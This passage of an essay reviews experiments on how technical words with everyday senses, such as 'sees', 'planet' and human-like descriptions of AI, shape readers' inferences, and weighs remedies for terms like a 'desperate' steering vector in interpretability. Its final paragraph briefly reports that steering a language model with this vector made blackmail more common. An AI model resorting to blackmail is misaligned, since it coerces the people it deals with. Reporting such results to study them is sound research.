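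Participants rated the plausibility of sentences such as "Jack sees the problems that lie behind him" and "Jack is aware of the problems that lie behind him". The two sentences mean the same thing on the intended reading, but all the groups rated the sentences with "sees" lower, by 0.40 standard deviations for the students, 0.78 for the specialists in perception, and 0.69 for the other philosophers.

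The gaps were bigger for philosophers than for students because philosophers tended to rate the sentences with "aware of" higher. Both groups rated the sentences with "sees" about equally low, so the bigger gaps don't mean that philosophers reason worse. Other results in the study suggest that philosophers are generally better at dropping an inference that the context rules out, but this skill didn't help them with "see", whose visual sense is much more common than its other senses.

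The philosophers were also more than twenty years older than the students on average, but Fischer and colleagues checked for effects of age and gender and ruled them out as explanations. They had also predicted that specialists in perception might have trouble with the ordinary sense of "aware of", because these specialists mostly read and write the phrase in its perceptual sense. The researchers found no sign of this, but with only 22 specialists they could easily have missed it.

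That failed prediction matters for interpretability because it bears on whether years of writing "the model represents X" make the technical sense the natural one. The study didn't test AI researchers, so its results don't settle the question, but they are a reason not to assume that expertise is enough.

### What remains hours later

All these experiments measured people's reactions while they were reading or just afterwards. Landes and Reuter (2025), in *Conceptual Revision in Action*, tested whether an explanation still affects how people think once they have moved on to something else. They chose the words "planet" and "dinosaur", which scientists use differently from most other people. Astronomers no longer count Pluto as a planet, and palaeontologists count birds as dinosaurs, which means dinosaurs aren't extinct.

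Landes and Reuter gave 730 people an explanation of one of the two words, either a text of about 200 words or a longer version with pictures. Between 1.5 and 73 hours later, the participants could take what looked like an unrelated survey. It came from a different account, had a different design, and included four other questions to disguise the real one. The disguise matters because people who recognise a follow-up test tend to give the answer they think the researchers want. After removing 12 people who guessed the purpose, Landes and Reuter had 548 responses, half of them given within about five hours of the explanation. They compared these with responses from 361 people who had read no explanation.

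Each person answered one of three kinds of question. Some completed a sentence beginning "Dinosaurs are" or "Pluto is". Others listed three characteristics that came to mind. The rest saw four items, including a seagull or Pluto, and decided which were dinosaurs or planets.

| Explanation | Completing a sentence | Listing characteristics | Sorting items |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Planet", text only | No clear change | No clear change | Changed |
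| "Planet", with pictures | Changed | Changed | Changed |
| "Dinosaur", text only | No clear change | No clear change | Changed |
| "Dinosaur", with pictures | No clear change | No clear change | Changed |

Landes and Reuter conclude that they succeeded in revising "planet" but largely failed with "dinosaur". People who had read about dinosaurs were much more likely than the comparison group to classify a seagull as a dinosaur. But when writing freely, they called dinosaurs extinct about as often as everyone else. The pictures may not explain the better result for "planet", since a direct comparison of the two versions found no significant difference.

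Someone who writes "extinct" may be thinking of *Tyrannosaurus* while knowing that birds count as dinosaurs too. The free answers are therefore weak evidence of what people believe, but better evidence of what comes to mind first. First associations are also a concern with "desperate", because a reader could correctly say that a paper doesn't claim its model has feelings and still picture a suffering mind whenever the word appears.

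To explore why the two words behaved differently, Landes and Reuter surveyed another 180 people. On a scale from −3 to 3, respondents rated Pluto's similarity to a typical planet at 0.45 and an eagle's similarity to a typical dinosaur at −1.17. About half already agreed that Pluto technically isn't a planet, but only 16% agreed that eagles are technically dinosaurs. Either difference might explain the result, and Landes and Reuter also suggest that removing something from a category may be easier than adding something to it. Their data can't separate these three explanations. Calling a language model desperate resembles the dinosaur case in all three respects. It extends the word to something very unlike a typical desperate person, and few readers have met the word in this sense before.

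The comparison is imperfect. People given the explanations were told that scientists had found a better way to classify things, and were invited to adopt it for good. Readers need to follow a stipulative definition only until the end of the paper. They also have less reason to remember it, because nobody has told them that the ordinary meaning is mistaken.

### Descriptions of AI

The experiment closest to our question is in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), which used descriptions of AI. The paper notes that critics of human-like language usually assume it changes how people see AI, but few have checked.

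The researchers edited published articles about language models and recommendation systems into two versions each, with the same substance. In one version, nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while in the other, nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". The "smart engines" that recommend films in the first version are "complex sets of algorithms" in the second. Participants in four groups each read seven or eight pages about one kind of system, in one style. A fifth group read unedited articles about catastrophic risks from AI.

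The participants were English speakers in the United States. Hou and colleagues excluded those who did badly on a reading test, leaving 815 of 900:

| Text | Human-like wording | Plain wording |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 175 | 162 |
| Recommendation systems | 191 | 190 |
| Catastrophic risks (unedited) | 97 in all | |

Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people might lose control of it, whether it will replace doctors and teachers, how well safety tests work, and whether AI is good for society. Hou and colleagues analysed the 13 resulting outcomes with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 10 in favour of "no effect" means the data are ten times as probable if the wording makes no difference as if it does. Bayes factors can therefore provide evidence that an effect is absent, whereas an ordinary significance test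 can only fail to find one.

When the researchers combined both kinds of system, 12 of the 13 outcomes favoured the hypothesis that wording made no difference, and the other was inconclusive. For language models alone, seven outcomes favoured no difference and five were inconclusive. The other, about whether AI will equal or surpass human teachers, gave weak evidence of an effect, which isn't surprising for one result out of 13.

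After reading the articles on catastrophic risks, people thought AI was worse for society than they had before (a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change) and had less confidence in safety testing (about 37). Since a single session of reading could shift these opinions, the other result isn't just due to people being unwilling to change their minds.

Some of the shift on safety testing may come from the questions themselves, because participants answered different questions on that topic before and after reading, always in the same order. The comparison between human-like and plain wording doesn't have this problem, because both groups answered the same questions in the same order.

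Hou and colleagues also asked participants to describe a conversation between a person and a chatbot, and counted the human-like expressions in the answers. Articles that described language models in human-like terms didn't lead people to use more of these expressions than plainly worded articles did. The articles on risks seemed to increase them. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this strong, but their Bayes factor is only 2.7, slightly lower than one they call weak in the next paragraph.

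According to Hou and colleagues, two earlier studies had similar results. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), Inie and colleagues found that human-like descriptions didn't affect how much people trusted an AI system overall. Dorsch and Deroy (2025) compared calling the AI in cars "trustworthy" with calling it "reliable", and found no overall effect on people's judgements either. Both studies suggest that any effect may depend on the product, the wording and what the researchers measure.

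Hou and colleagues allow that wording may still matter. A study of this size could miss a small effect, and repeated exposure might have a larger one. Most people have read for years that AI "thinks" and "learns", and eight pages of plain prose may be too little to undo that.

### Inferences and attitudes

Fischer's experiments and Hou's measure different things, which may be why Fischer's seem to show that words mislead people and Hou's seem to show that they don't. Fischer and his co-authors ask whether a particular word makes a particular conclusion seem plausible, such as whether "looked small" suggests that Eve thought the ships were small. Hou and colleagues ask whether several pages of text change people's opinions about jobs, safety and society. Someone could finish an article picturing a machine that thinks and makes decisions, and still hold the same opinion about AI teachers as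 before.

Hou and colleagues also did not ask whether AI systems believe, feel or intend anything. Their closest questions were how much responsibility the AI itself bears for harm and whether people might lose control of it. Both were among the inconclusive outcomes for language models.

People can also reason from an idea that they would reject if asked about it. Fischer describes an experiment by Guterstam and colleagues, who showed participants pictures of a tilted object and asked how far it could lean before it fell. When the picture included someone looking at the object, the answers changed as though the person's gaze were pushing on it with a force of about a hundredth of a newton. Yet 95% of the participants denied that anything comes out of people's eyes. A survey could miss an assumption like this about language models.

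None of these studies compared readers of an AI text that included a definition with readers of the same text without it. Existing methods would make this experiment fairly easy. Researchers could take a page about steering with the "desperate" vector and prepare four versions: one that leaves the word undefined, one that defines it, one that defines it and states that the result doesn't show that the model feels anything, and one that replaces "desperate" with "state D". They could question readers right after they read the page, and again the next day in a disguised survey.

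Researchers would need to choose the questions carefully. Readers of the story about the ships are wrong if they infer that Eve thought the ships were small. Researchers can't mark "the model feels desperate" right or wrong in the same way, because nobody knows whether it does. But readers who say that *the study showed* the model feels desperate have misread the study, even if the model does feel that way. Researchers could also ask readers whether the model would still be desperate in its next conversation. Readers might infer this from the everyday meaning of "desperate", but Anthropic's results give no reason to expect it.

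People might infer a mind from a model's behavior as well as from the words used to describe it. A laptop has "memory", but hardly anyone thinks it remembers the way a person does. A chatbot, however, talks and may say that it is frightened. Even a perfect definition in a research paper would not remove that evidence, so an experiment should also measure what people believed about the model before they read anything.

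### Other words, labels and disclaimers

McDermott's remedy was to replace the suggestive name. LaCroix and colleagues agree, and recommend plain technical language wherever outsiders are likely to misread a term. The word "desperate" can't make readers think of the feeling if it isn't used. But readers also lose the useful associations, as they do with "state D". For example, "error" is more neutral than "hallucination", but readers can no longer tell from it that the model made something up.

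A misleading term is also harder to replace once it has caught on. Lipton and Steinhardt point out that every later author must then confuse some readers, either by keeping the term or by using an unfamiliar one. Hou's results suggest that plain wording won't change public opinion much in the short run, but that is no reason to avoid it when it could prevent a specific misunderstanding.

As a compromise, Fischer suggests choosing a familiar word whose ordinary meaning the author doesn't have to cancel, because people find it much easier to add to what they associate with a word than to take something away. He proposes asking a sample of people to list a word's typical features, then checking whether the new definition rules any out. If it rules out a feature that usually goes with the ones it keeps, the author should look for another word.

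We can apply this test informally to the vocabulary of interpretability. "Carries information about desperation" describes what a successful probe shows, so readers have nothing to set aside. "Represents desperation" requires some readers to set aside the idea that the state could be wrong. "The model is desperate" requires all readers to set aside the idea that the model feels desperate, which is probably the first thing they would list.

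Sometimes an author has to keep a word with a dominant everyday sense, but that sense may mislead readers less over time. Fischer mentions the ending "-phobic", which people once associated mainly with medical conditions such as claustrophobia. Activists made it common in words like "homophobic" and "xenophobic". Readers of "homophobic" still briefly infer a mental health condition, but this no longer affects their later conclusions. A technical sense of "represents" could become as familiar to people who read interpretability papers every week, though occasional readers wouldn't get that much practice.

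Another remedy is to name the sense, as in "represents in the weak sense" or "functional emotion". If Fischer is right about phrases like "in a special sense", the label alone won't stop the unwanted inference, but his claim that it *cannot* goes further than the evidence. The context in the story about the ships weakened the inference considerably, and anything that makes people read more carefully may weaken it further. Even if a label doesn't change what readers infer, a reviewer can use it to hold a paper to its stated sense. If a paper says "in the weak sense", the reviewer can point to the sentence where the paper uses the strong one.

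Authors can also state which conclusions readers shouldn't draw. Of these remedies, this one has the best support in the experiments, although LaCroix and colleagues regard disclaimers as inadequate and are right that a footnote doesn't excuse a misleading title. In one experiment, a text of about 200 words changed how people classified Pluto and seagulls several hours later, even though they didn't know anyone was testing them. A statement such as "these results don't show that the model feels anything" might similarly change how readers answer a direct question about what the study found, but the same experiment suggests it would have less effect on what first comes to mind.

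Where the statement appears probably also matters. Fischer expects readers to suppress an unwanted feature completely only if the surrounding words make it very clear that the feature doesn't apply. A definition in a paper's second section is too far from a sentence in the ninth to do that. The author could instead write beside the result, "Adding the 'desperate' vector made blackmail more common; we did not test whether the model felt anything." This is longer than "desperation drove the model to blackmail", but someone who reads or quotes only the longer sentence will still know what the researchers found.
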